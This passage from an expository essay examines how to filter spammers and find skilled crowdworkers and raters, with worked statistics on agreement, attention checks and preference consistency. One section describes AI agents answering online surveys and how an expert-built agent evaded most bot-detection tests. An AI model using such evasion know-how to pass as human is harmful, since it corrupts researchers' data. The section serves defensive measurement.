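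None of the filters managed this on the survey, however many people they removed. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa managed it only while they removed fewer than 10% of workers, or about 12 people, and CrowdTruth soon did worse than no filtering. At the break-even point, only about 6 of the 12 people removed are spammers, so about 13 of the 19 spammers remain. The best results came from removing 2–4% of workers, or two to five people. Removing more generally made the remaining answers less varied and eventually moved the averages away from those of honest workers, partly because the filters discarded people with minority opinions.

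To find out why, Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers. When the spammers answered at random, all three filters did better than removing nobody. When they always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so it rated spammers who always gave that answer as highly competent.

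A spammer who gives the same answer every time can score higher on simple agreement than honest workers do. Suppose that on every item 60% of people honestly say "safe", 25% say "unsafe" and 15% are unsure. A spammer who always says "safe" agrees with a randomly chosen honest worker 60% of the time. Two honest workers agree only 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time, so removing people with low agreement would remove honest workers first.

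The real spammers were not very random either. Most were indistinguishable from honest workers in the variety of their answers and their filter scores. The minority who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer throughout. The random guesser in the earlier calculations is therefore unusually easy to catch.

This counts against the claim that a requester can remove poor workers with few mistakes, at least for opinion tasks when the labels are the only evidence. On the survey, at least half of the people removed at every cutoff would have been honest. But the dataset creators had identified these spammers using attention checks, information such as timing, and manual inspection, and Fleisig and colleagues expect that adding such evidence to the filters would help. They also admit that the creators may have made some wrong decisions, and any honest people mislabelled as spammers would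 naturally have labels that look honest. The result is a strong warning about a common practice, but because it comes from only two datasets, it gives a weak estimate of how many spammers escape.

### When a language model does the work

A worker who pastes each question into a language model gives varied, sensible answers and has little trouble passing an attention check. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on one summarising task had used a language model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Veselovsky and colleagues later found that up to 24% of workers did so even after being asked not to.

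Rilla and colleagues recorded copying and pasting in a pilot study on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied, pasted or did both. This doesn't prove that a model wrote their answers, since some may have wanted a translation or moved their own text around. But one response included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

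An AI agent may be able to answer a survey in a worker's place. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completed whole surveys. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks and gave answers that were consistent with one another. Researchers therefore can't rely on these checks to prove that a respondent is human, but the experiment didn't measure how many survey respondents are agents.

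Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a single survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform. An agent would need an account that passed identity checks, built up a believable history and didn't behave like hundreds of other accounts. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction still matters because a platform can check things that a requester never sees.

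In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far on how common it is for AI agents to answer online surveys. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took a survey in person, on several AI agents, and on respondents from seven online sources. Five tests worked well, none of them ordinary attention checks. One looked for typing patterns unlike a person's, one for knowledge that people seldom have, and two for responses to instructions that only software could read. The fifth was a commercial bot detector.

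Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent working on its own failed at least one. The table shows failure rates online, and its last column estimates how many of those who failed were human, assuming every agent fails and people online fail as often as people tested in person.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test | Estimated share of failures who were human |
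|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 39% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 26% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 20% |
| CintTheorem | 11.8% | 18% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 15% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 10% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 4% |

The same tests are therefore much safer to act on in some pools than in others. The estimates are rough, because the 2.4% comes from five people and the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 5.4%. At the upper end, nearly all the failures on Prolific could come from humans. People at home may also paste text or look up answers, which would make them fail more often than people sitting with a researcher.

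Some agents did get through. When a person helped one commercial agent, it failed only 67% of the time. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed every one except the commercial bot detector, which it did not attempt. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment, though the cost could fall quickly. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests, because knowing them in advance made evasion possible.

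Platforms have their own AI detectors. Prolific's identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The lead researcher works for Prolific. The AI surveys came from only five systems, 25 from each, so the test gives little evidence of how well the detector would catch other systems. Even with no errors in 124 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2.4%.

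Requesters can also disable pasting, show instructions as images, or collect spoken answers. Rilla and colleagues report that asking people not to use models and restricting copying both reduce model use somewhat. They warn that newer models can read images and that recording people raises privacy problems. A worker who can't paste may instead type a careless answer.

Workers who contribute nothing themselves can reach the top of the ranking by using a language model. Suppose a pool of 200 includes 10 excellent workers who get 85% of hard questions right, and 12 people who use a model that gets 95% right. A requester who hires the top 20 scorers will probably hire more model users than excellent workers. A hard test helps separate the best workers from ordinary ones, but it also favours people who use a model.

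Whether it matters that an answer came from an AI model depends on the task. If the task is to identify birds in photographs, a correct label is useful wherever it comes from, although the requester could have got it from the model directly. If the task is to say what people like, a model's answer is useless however sensible it sounds. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that answers questions about a shampoo fluently and at length but has never used it.

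### What mistakes cost

Keeping too many bad workers biases results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This example may overstate the usual bias, because people who use AI to answer surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others do.

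Removing too many people also causes bias and wastes money. Zhang and colleagues decided not to use some checks that were each failed by more than 16% of the people tested in person. A requester who relied on one of these checks would throw out that share of honest responses, and the people lost might differ from the rest in age, language or patience.

Workers can take a long time to repair their approval ratings after wrongful rejections. If a worker with 500 accepted tasks and no rejections has a batch of 20 wrongly rejected, their rating falls from 100% to 96.2%. To get back to 99%, they need 1,480 more accepted tasks without another rejection, or about 58 hours of lower-paid work at the pace implied by Kummerfeld's figures.

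Losing an account is worse. Kauffman, who helped run a workers' organisation called Turkopticon, describes suspensions caused by faulty algorithms. Some security rules could ban people for sharing an internet address, even with family in the same house.

The requester saves very little by refusing to pay. In the Prolific sample, 12 of 200 participants failed at least one AI test, and perhaps five of them were human. Withholding the $1 fee from all 12 would have saved $12. Dropping their answers and paying them anyway would have protected the data just as well.

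## Experiments that tried to find the best workers

Removing spammers leaves honest workers of varying skill. Several research groups have also tried to find the workers who do a difficult task best, and some clearly succeeded. In one large attempt, the chosen workers agreed closely with each other, but it is doubtful whether their answers were correct.

### From 200 workers to 12

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge computer-written summaries of articles. (This is a different team from the one that tested for AI agents.) They began with 200 workers in the United States, each with more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%.

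Each worker studied six qualities of a good summary, such as being grammatical and containing the article's most important information. They then judged three summaries, answering yes or no for each quality. To check attention, the last summary came with an instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers.

Despite their high ratings, 62 of the 200 workers failed the attention check. Another 112 passed it but disagreed with the researchers' own answers more than once. That left 26 people, 8 with no mistakes and 18 with one. Passing therefore required much more than attention, but the test was short, with three summaries and six qualities giving at most 18 judgements. A worker who agreed with the researchers 80% of the time would have a 10% chance of making at most one mistake, and one who agreed 90% of the time would have a 45% chance. In the pool from the earlier calculations,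 with 130 ordinary workers and 10 excellent ones, about 13 ordinary workers and 4 or 5 excellent ones would pass such a test.

The 26 workers then faced a longer task of ten batches, each with one article and four summaries to score from 1 to 10. A batch took about five minutes and paid 75 cents. Nineteen started and 12 finished. Everyone who finished passed, whatever scores they gave, so this stage mainly tested stamina. One of the 12 submitted most batches in less time than it usually takes to read the article. Leaving this person out raised the group's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454.

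The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. The cost was low partly because the first test paid only $1 for about half an hour's work. It would have been about $107 per worker at $7.50 an hour, the rate for the longer task.

Zhang and colleagues next gave the 12 workers a new task. Each of 30 batches contained a reference summary and four others. For each of the four, workers scored from 1 to 5 how much of its information appeared in the reference, and how much of the reference's information appeared in it. Eight of the 12 finished within a week. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to 276 workers who met the same minimum requirements but had taken no test, and to workers from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers recruit good workers. They also used MACE, the model of spamming described earlier, to pick out the more reliable of the 276.

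| Source of ratings | Workers at the start | Share kept | Workers per batch | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 276 | 100% | 20 | 0.080 |
| MACE, moderate threshold | 276 | 19.2% | 2.4 | 0.380 |
| CloudResearch | 45 | 17.8% | 8 | 0.513 |
| Test and long task | 200 | 4% | 8 | 0.534 |

Simpler remedies did little to raise agreement among the 276 workers. Keeping only the 25 who had spent long enough reading and had finished at least three batches left alpha almost unchanged. Taking the median of every five workers raised it to only 0.188. MACE reached an alpha of 0.754 at its strictest threshold, but this left 12 of the 30 batches with no ratings and the rest with 1.2 workers each on average. MACE selects workers partly by their agreement on these same ratings, so some of the rise in agreement is automatic. The tested workers had qualified on earlier tasks rather than on these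 ratings, which makes their alpha of 0.534 more impressive.

Testing people first was also cheaper. The eight tested workers cost $27 each on the new task, which evidently excludes recruitment. With the $514 for recruitment added, each of their ratings of a batch cost about $3. Each rating kept under MACE's moderate threshold cost almost $6, because the researchers had also paid for the many ratings they discarded.

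### Whether the chosen workers were right

Zhang and colleagues checked correctness by comparing the workers' median scores with those of experts on 50 questions from the new task. The rank correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the tested workers could have matched the experts fairly well or tended to contradict them. The correlations for MACE and CloudResearch were 0.10 and 0.08, with similarly wide intervals.

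With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.03 should have an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, but the published interval is about as wide as ten questions would give. The paper's appendix lists the median scores for all 50 questions, and calculating the tested workers' correlation from that list gives about 0.33, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55. It is unclear why the published figure is so much lower. If 0.33 is right, the workers' scores were modestly related to the experts'.

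The experts were an imperfect standard, since their alpha on these questions was only 0.52. On the longer task, three researchers had an alpha of 0.20, well below the workers'. But noise in the experts' answers is unlikely to explain the whole result, because scores from the language model GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with the same answers. Scoring all 240 questions with GPT-4 would have cost about 32 cents.

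One of the 50 questions shows how people can agree on a strange answer. The reference summary said that it is rare for a chief executive to avoid the press. The other summary said "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight". When asked how much of that statement appeared in the reference summary, the experts gave a median score of 1, the lowest possible. The tested workers and the CloudResearch workers both gave a median of 5, the highest. Perhaps they had misunderstood the scale or the question in the same way. (Judging them by their agreement with each other could not have revealed this.)

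So the procedure produced agreement on a new task, but it is still unclear whether it found people who judge summaries correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the longer task, which seems sensible because 40 scores per person would provide far more evidence than the short test did.

### People who recognise AI-written text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had a much better standard of correctness in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, because they knew which articles came from an AI model. They collected articles from American newspapers and magazines, and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Each of their five sets contained 30 human articles and 30 AI ones.

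Five freelancers from Upwork judged the first set. Four of them either never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. On average, these four caught 57% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is little better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The fifth freelancer edited AI-written text every day and got 58 of the 60 articles right.

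Russell and colleagues suspected that this experience was the reason, so they tried ten more freelancers who often used language models and worked as editors or writers. Each first judged five articles that at most two of the original five people had judged correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the set, where four of them reached the pass mark of 54 out of 60. Someone guessing at random would pass the five-article test 19% of the time but would have practically no chance of passing the longer one.

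The four new people and the original high scorer then judged 240 more articles. These included text from newer models, paraphrased text, and text from a model told to avoid the clues the five had said they looked for. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once.

The researchers chose these workers by their scores on the first set, so those scores overstate the workers' accuracy. They averaged 94.7% on those 60 articles and 89.7% on the next 240. Luck and harder articles probably each explain some of the fall, but more than half of it comes from one worker. This worker judged 172 of the first 180 articles correctly. The researchers then switched to the model o1-pro, and the worker identified 5 of its 30 articles in one set and none in the next. Its articles contained contractions and slang, which the worker took as signs of a human writer.

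An excellent record can therefore lose its value when the material changes. A requester who had hired only this person after 180 articles would have had no warning, but on the panel the other four members outvoted this person's errors. The five relied on different clues, from stock vocabulary to how natural the quotations sounded, which presumably made them less likely to misjudge the same articles. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is wrong on 2 or 3 articles in 300, so a single mistake is about what one would expect.

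The evidence that frequent use of language models produces this skill is weaker. Of the 11 people with the right background, 5 qualified, and of the 4 without it, none did. If background made no difference, all five successes would still fall among the 11 about 15% of the time. Six of the ten later recruits failed, so a requester who chose people by background alone would have been wrong more often than right. Background was at most useful for deciding whom to test, and the tests were still needed to identify the good judges.

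### Forecasters and groups with a useful background

Selection has also worked in forecasting. In the 2010s, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led a team of volunteers who estimated the probabilities of world events in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. After each year, they put roughly the top 2% of their forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

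The superforecasters stayed well ahead in later years, so skill must have played a large part in their original scores. But they also worked with other very good forecasters, which may have improved their later results.

Building a record like this for each person takes many resolved questions. In *The Wisdom of Minority*, Li, Zhao and Fuxman (2014) proposed looking for groups instead. Their method searches for characteristics, such as education, field of study or age, that go with better work on a particular task, then offers further work to people with those characteristics. The same researchers' patent application, *Worker Group Identification*, describes detecting a characteristic shared by workers whose accuracy is above a threshold and sending additional tasks to that group.

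A group can be easier to assess than a person because its members' answers can be pooled. Suppose 20 nurses and 80 other people each answer ten medical questions, and the nurses get 80% right while the others get 70%. With only ten answers, the standard error of one person's accuracy is about 13 or 14 percentage points. But the nurses have given 200 answers in total and the others 800, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is only about 3.3 points, or somewhat more if skill varies within each group. The 10-point gap is therefore fairly strong evidence that nurses do better on average, even though the requester can't yet tell which nurses are good.

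Li and colleagues report that on real datasets, targeting such groups significantly improved the final answers for the same budget, and in some cases for less money. But a requester who tests 20 irrelevant characteristics at the usual 5% level should expect one to look useful by chance, so the chosen group needs a second test on new questions. Excluding people for a characteristic such as age may also be unfair or illegal, even when the statistics are sound. It is also hard to predict an individual's work from a group's average, as the six failures among Russell and colleagues' recruits suggest.

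### What the successful searches had in common

Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and Russell and colleagues knew who or what had written each article, so in both cases the people running the search could keep testing those they had selected on new material. Zhang and colleagues could compare workers only with other people's opinions, on a handful of summaries.

The large differences between people also helped. By the formula for test length, about 11 articles are enough to tell a guesser from someone who is right 90% of the time, and Russell and colleagues used 60. Most people without the right experience were close to guessing, so the good judges stood out but, unusually, ordinary people were hard to tell from spammers. The 60 articles could not show which of the five was best. Two of them scored 58 and 59 on the first set, and the one who scored 59 got only 45 on the next.

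For hard tasks with known answers, where the best workers do much better than typical ones, these results are evidence against the claim that good workers are always harder to find than bad ones. They provide much less support for trying to identify the best worker in a group where everyone is good.

### Selection and training

An experiment can end with excellent workers because the researchers selected or trained them. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) did both at the same time. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to different methods of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage, aiming for questions that people could answer but language models found difficult.

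One group only wrote questions. Another completed a tutorial with quizzes and practice questions, then wrote questions in three rounds. Three experts graded samples of each worker's questions for clarity, difficulty, creativity and the quality of the wrong options. After each round, the workers received feedback and the top 80% stayed. Of the 150 people who finished a tutorial in this group or a similar one described below, 20% reached the final round.

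The questions from the expert-graded group were harder for models. Nangia and colleagues compared questions where every checker had agreed on the answer, which excludes most of the ambiguous ones. On questions from the simple group, people were right 99.1% of the time and the model RoBERTa 92.1%. On questions from the expert-graded group, people were right 99.3% of the time and RoBERTa 85.4%. A stronger model, UnifiedQA, fell from 96.2% to 92.5%. People did no worse on the expert-graded questions, so the extra difficulty for models was probably genuine.

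A third group followed almost the same procedure, but after the first round of writing, the experts promoted the top 20% of workers to do the grading. This worked much worse. RoBERTa was right on 88.9% of the final questions and UnifiedQA on 97.1%, slightly more than for the group with no training. The promoted workers' grades had an alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts. Most of the increase in difficulty came between the first and second rounds, the only stage of writing that experts had graded. A requester therefore can't assume that workers who write good questions will be good at judging other workers' questions.

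This result cannot show how much of the improvement came from dropping the weaker writers and how much from the feedback. Separating the two would take two more groups, one given feedback with nobody dropped and one with its weakest members dropped but no feedback. A check that needs no extra groups is to give the people who pass a test a second test of the same kind before any training. In the earlier example with 200 workers, those who scored 19 or 20 out of 20 had a true accuracy of 83%, compared with 71.5% for the whole pool. If they scored 88% after training, selection would account for the first 11.5 points and training or practice for the other 5.

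Russell and colleagues never told anyone which articles they had got wrong, so their result comes almost entirely from selecting workers rather than training them. Zhang and colleagues' workers had studied definitions and examples before qualifying, which might explain some of their agreement. But the CloudResearch workers agreed almost as closely on the new task without going through that procedure, which suggests that the training was not essential, at least for agreement.

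If the skill comes mostly from training, it makes sense for a requester to teach ordinary workers instead of looking for rare ones. Nangia and colleagues paid about $120 to each person who completed the expert-graded training, for six or seven hours of work, and experts spent an average of 30 minutes grading each worker. If only the final round's questions are counted, each cost $3.76 without the experts' time and about $4.23 with it, compared with $1.75 in the simple group. After training, a question cost $1.75 in both groups, so the extra cost per question would shrink in a larger project.

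### How much the best workers add

Even a successful search for better workers may not be worth its cost, because a requester can often get the same accuracy by paying for more ordinary workers. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote on yes-or-no items. The middle column assumes that everyone makes mistakes independently. The last column assumes that ordinary workers all get the same 10% of items wrong but make fewer mistakes on the rest, so each is still right 80% of the time. It also assumes that those items don't mislead the better workers.

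| Voters | Independent mistakes | Ordinary workers share some mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Three right 80% of the time, plus two who guess | 82.4% | 81.7% |
| Three right 80% of the time | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Five right 80% of the time | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Seven right 80% of the time | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Three right 90% of the time | 97.2% | 97.2% |

When workers make mistakes independently, removing the two guessers adds 7.2 percentage points. Replacing the three remaining workers with better ones adds another 7.6, so finding good workers helps about as much here as removing bad ones. But seven ordinary workers do nearly as well as the three better ones, and a requester can hire them without knowing who is best.

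Adding more ordinary workers can also reduce the effect of spammers, though less efficiently. Five ordinary workers and two guessers are right 90.4% of the time, about the same as three ordinary workers alone. The requester would pay for seven answers to get the accuracy of three, and removing the guessers costs much less.

If an answer costs 5 cents, using three better workers instead of seven ordinary ones saves 20 cents per item. If each better worker cost $43 to find, as in Zhang and colleagues' search, the requester would recover the $129 after 645 items. At $107 each, it would take about 1,600 items. These estimates depend on the search finding people who are right 90% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues could not show. They also depend on three people being willing to do the whole job, but a third of the 12 workers in that search did not finish the next task.

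Good workers are much more valuable when ordinary workers make the same mistakes. In the last column, no number of ordinary workers can get above 90%, because they all fail on the same tenth of the items. Three better workers who aren't fooled by those items reach 97.2%. But agreement is least useful for finding good workers in this case, so the requester would need some items with known answers.

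### When a small crowd beats a large one

Requesters can use a small group of good workers instead of one top worker or a large crowd. Li and Liu, whose method hires a few top scorers, cite a 2013 study by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. It found that the pooled answers of three to six high-quality judges are often more accurate than those of much larger crowds.

This can happen because most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. If people estimate a number without bias and make independent errors of the same size, averaging five estimates removes 80% of one person's expected squared error, and averaging 50 removes 98%.

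Adding less accurate judges can make a crowd's average worse if they share a bias. Suppose five good judges have no bias and an error variance of 4, so the expected squared error of their average is 4/5 = 0.8. Another 45 people have an error variance of 9. If these people are also unbiased, the average of all 50 has an expected squared error of only 0.17. If the 45 all tend to overestimate by 1, the average of all 50 tends to be too high by 0.9. Its expected squared error is then 0.9² + 0.17 = 0.98, which is higher than the 0.8 for the five good judges alone.

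A weighted vote can avoid some of this damage by giving weaker workers less influence. Li and Liu note that extra workers could never make the result worse if the requester knew everyone's reliability perfectly and had an ideal way of combining the answers. In practice, the requester must estimate reliability from limited data, and every weak worker adds another uncertain weight.

Li and Liu gave 31 workers general-knowledge questions. They ranked the workers by a ten-question test, then pooled the top scorers' answers with a version of Dawid and Skene's method. Accuracy rose as they added the first few workers, but fell once the pool had about ten or more. They think the less reliable workers made the method worse at estimating who was right.

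Relying on a small crowd is also safer than relying on a single top scorer. The top scorer on a ten-question test may just have been lucky, but it is less likely that everyone in a group of six was. In a more extreme example, one of the five members of Russell and colleagues' panel missed every AI article in a set of 60, but the majority still classified all 60 correctly.

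## What counts as a good judge of open-ended answers

The searches that clearly found good workers had known answers to test them on. When raters say which of two open-ended AI answers is better, the requester usually has no key to mark them against, and must first decide what a good rater would be. A requester could reasonably want people who are:

- consistent with themselves, so that they choose the same answer when they see a pair again
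- in agreement with an expert standard, the judgements of people whom the requester has designated as experts
- typical of a stated population, such as the users of a product
- right about qualities that somebody could in principle check, such as factual accuracy

These can identify different people as good judges, even on a single pair of answers. Suppose a parent helping with a child's school talk asks an AI system when people first landed on the Moon. One answer is warm, suggests an opening line for the talk and gives the date as July 1968. The other just says "20 July 1969", which is correct. Suppose also that 60% of parents prefer the warm answer, and that the requester's experts call the pair a tie because the warm answer gets the date wrong and the other doesn't help with the talk. Four raters each see the pair twice.

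| Rater | Choices | Consistent | Agrees with the experts | Sides with most parents | Picks the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Warm, warm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Curt, curt | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Carla | Tie, tie | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dan | Warm, curt | No | No | Once | Once |

Consistency rules out Dan but doesn't determine which of the other three to hire. A company that wants its AI system to get facts right should hire Ben, and one that wants parents to enjoy using it may learn more from Ana.

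Sometimes the right answer depends on the population. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of a game in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. A researcher could find out the correct amount by asking members of the community how much a player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return.

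Being typical is also an odd thing to look for in one person. If parents split 60/40 on every pair, an ordinary parent is in the minority 40% of the time. A rater who always sides with the majority predicts parents' preferences well but doesn't answer as an ordinary parent would. A requester who wants to represent parents needs a panel with the right mix of people, because no single parent is the "best" one. So the fourth premise, that there is a standard for measuring "good", can hold for factual accuracy but fail for taste within the same pair of answers.

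### Why guessers are harder to catch

Honest disagreement also makes spammers harder to screen out. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of honest raters prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other. Two honest raters then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a spammer who picks at random agrees with an honest rater 50% of the time. By the formula for test length, telling these rates apart takes about 418 pairs. With an answer key, it takes about 11 questions to tell a guesser from a worker who is right 90% of the time.

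An honest rater will pick the answer most people prefer 70% of the time and a guesser 50%, so if the requester somehow knows which answer that is, about 63 pairs are enough to tell the two raters apart.

| How honest raters split | How often two of them agree | Pairs needed, comparing with one other rater | Pairs needed, comparing with a known majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 52% | about 6,760 | 266 |
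| 70/30 | 58% | 418 | 63 |
| 80/20 | 68% | 78 | 25 |
| 90/10 | 82% | 21 | 11 |

These figures allow a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, assuming that everyone has to choose a side, all pairs split the same way, spammers guess at random, and every honest rater is equally likely to be in the minority on any pair.

A 70/30 split is fairly severe but not absurd. It corresponds to a kappa of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for an 80/20 split and 0.64 for a 90/10 split. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites kappas of 0.27 for a well-known dataset of emotions in text and 0.46 for one of hate speech. The comparison is only rough, because those raters weren't choosing between two answers.

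For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually good data on how much people disagree about AI answers. They took 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and made ten pairs of answers to each. Twenty-five people judged each pair on a five-point scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", giving 12,500 choices. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across all five options.

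With 25 votes per pair, a requester can usually see which answer most people prefer. If everyone has to choose, the majority of 25 votes will be wrong only about 2% of the time when the true split is 70/30, and about 15% of the time when it is 60/40. But most datasets have only a few ratings per pair, and even 25 votes don't help much in spotting poor raters if each rater does little work. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings, including scores of single answers, from 2,296 raters, or about 14 each. That is far too few to catch a guesser at a 70/30 split, even if the requester knows which answer the majority prefers.

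Instead, they screened raters before the task, requiring English as a first language, at least a high-school diploma, at least 100 earlier submissions and an approval rating of at least 99%. None of these requirements tests whether a person can judge a metaphor. AI models would have been a poor substitute for an answer key, because the scores of six leading reward models had a rank correlation of only about 0.33 with people's average ratings of single answers.

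Allowing ties changes what counts as agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-written research ideas gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. Most of their disagreements involved a tie. A requester might therefore count only opposite verdicts against a rater, but this rule would miss a spammer who calls every pair a tie.

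### Checks that need no answer key

Requesters can run several checks without knowing which answer is better. Like the tests of consistency and discrimination described earlier, these checks can disqualify a rater but can't show that a rater is good.

The simplest way to check a judge's consistency is to show them the same pair of answers again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between answers from AI systems that drew on stored information about the user, then repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. "Slightly better" choices were the least stable, and the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test models.

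These people were presumably trying to answer honestly. It takes about 78 repeated pairs to distinguish someone who repeats 68% of their choices from a guesser who repeats 50%, which is more than most raters would tolerate. Repeating only the pairs on which a rater claimed a strong preference should greatly reduce that number. If honest raters repeated 90% of those choices, 11 pairs would be enough.

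Repeating a pair is more useful if the two answers swap positions the second time. A rater who always picks the answer on the left looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but contradicts themselves every time if it changes. An honest rater who repeats 68% of their choices will contradict themselves on all of five swapped pairs only 0.3% of the time. Swapping doesn't help catch random guessers, who repeat half of their choices whatever the order.

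*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test that combined a long delay with reversed order and included pairs of identical answers. Raters scored how similar the answers in each pair were and gave the identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 cases. In a preference task, an identical pair would expose a rater who claimed to like one copy much better, but not a spammer who calls everything a tie.

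A requester can also look for circular preferences. If a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three fits all of those choices. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the usual measure, in which 1 means that a rater's choices contain no circles and 0 means that they contain as many as possible:

consistency = 1 − (circular triples / largest possible number of circular triples)

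Five answers give ten pairs to compare and ten possible triples, of which at most five can be circular. On average, someone who chooses at random makes a quarter of the triples (2.5) circular and so scores 0.5. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like labels to appear on maps, used this measure to check whether each participant could make reliable judgements.

Circles seem to be rare among people who are trying. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), crowd workers compared documents found by a search engine. When they had to choose, their pooled judgements were free of circles in 96% of triples. An earlier study had found an average of 99% for individual judges. If honest raters avoid circles 99% of the time, a requester who tested ten separate triples (30 comparisons) and allowed no circles would catch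 94% of guessers and wrongly fail about 10% of honest raters. Metaphors may well be harder to rank than search results, so more honest raters might fail.

Ties complicate this check too. When workers could call two documents equal, only 75% of triples were consistent, and when A tied with B and B with C, A tied with C only 32% of the time. Even a careful rater may find A and B too close to call, and likewise B and C, but still see that A is better than C.

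The quickest way to catch guessers is probably the planted pair mentioned at the start, in which one answer is plainly bad, such as a reply to a different question. The requester knows which answer raters should choose, at least when the other is this poor. The table shows how some raters would do on all of these checks.

| Rater | Same pair again | Same pair, order swapped | Circular preferences | Bad answer that is short | Bad answer that is long |
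|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Always picks the left answer | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Always picks the longer answer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Reads carefully | Fails on close pairs | Fails on close pairs | Usually passes | Passes | Passes |

A rater who always picks the longer answer does at least as well as a careful rater on every check except the last, because an answer's length never changes and length always puts answers in a clear order. A requester can catch this rater with a planted pair in which the bad answer is longer, but only after thinking of length as a possible shortcut. Another rater may choose the answer that sounds more confident or has more bullet points, and each shortcut needs its own planted pair.

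### Minority views and mistakes

The earlier figures assumed that different honest raters are in the minority on different items. Suppose instead that the same 30% always are, perhaps because they like short answers and everyone else likes long ones. Someone in this minority agrees with a randomly chosen honest rater 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a guesser and 70% for someone in the majority. A requester who removes people with low agreement will therefore remove the whole minority before any guessers. A reward model trained on the remaining choices would then learn that almost nobody prefers short answers.

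The main objection to filtering raters by agreement is that it can remove honest people with unusual opinions. Fleisig and colleagues saw something like this happen with their own filters. They argue that such people are worth keeping because their answers can show that an item is ambiguous or that some raters know more than others.

Paying people for agreement can cause a related problem, because somebody with unusual tastes may earn less for the same effort. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) presents a way to pay for comparisons without an answer key, meant to reward honest opinions. Such a scheme could give a lazy rater a reason to read the answers. On data about sushi preferences, real answers generally earned more than uninformed ones. The gap was slightly smaller when the data covered everybody than when it covered a selected group, and the researchers suspect this was because people from different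 backgrounds had less compatible tastes.

Some disagreement, however, is simply error. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) notes that disagreement about whether a comment is toxic doesn't always come from real differences in how people see the comment. A requester who keeps every unusual answer for the sake of diversity will also keep the spammers' answers.

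Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate genuine disagreement from unreliable rating. Their method extends MACE, the model of spamming that Fleisig and colleagues tested, by letting each group of raters have its own right answer to each item. If most older raters call a joke offensive and most younger ones don't, the model can treat both answers as genuine. An older rater who often disagrees with other older raters on such items will look less reliable.

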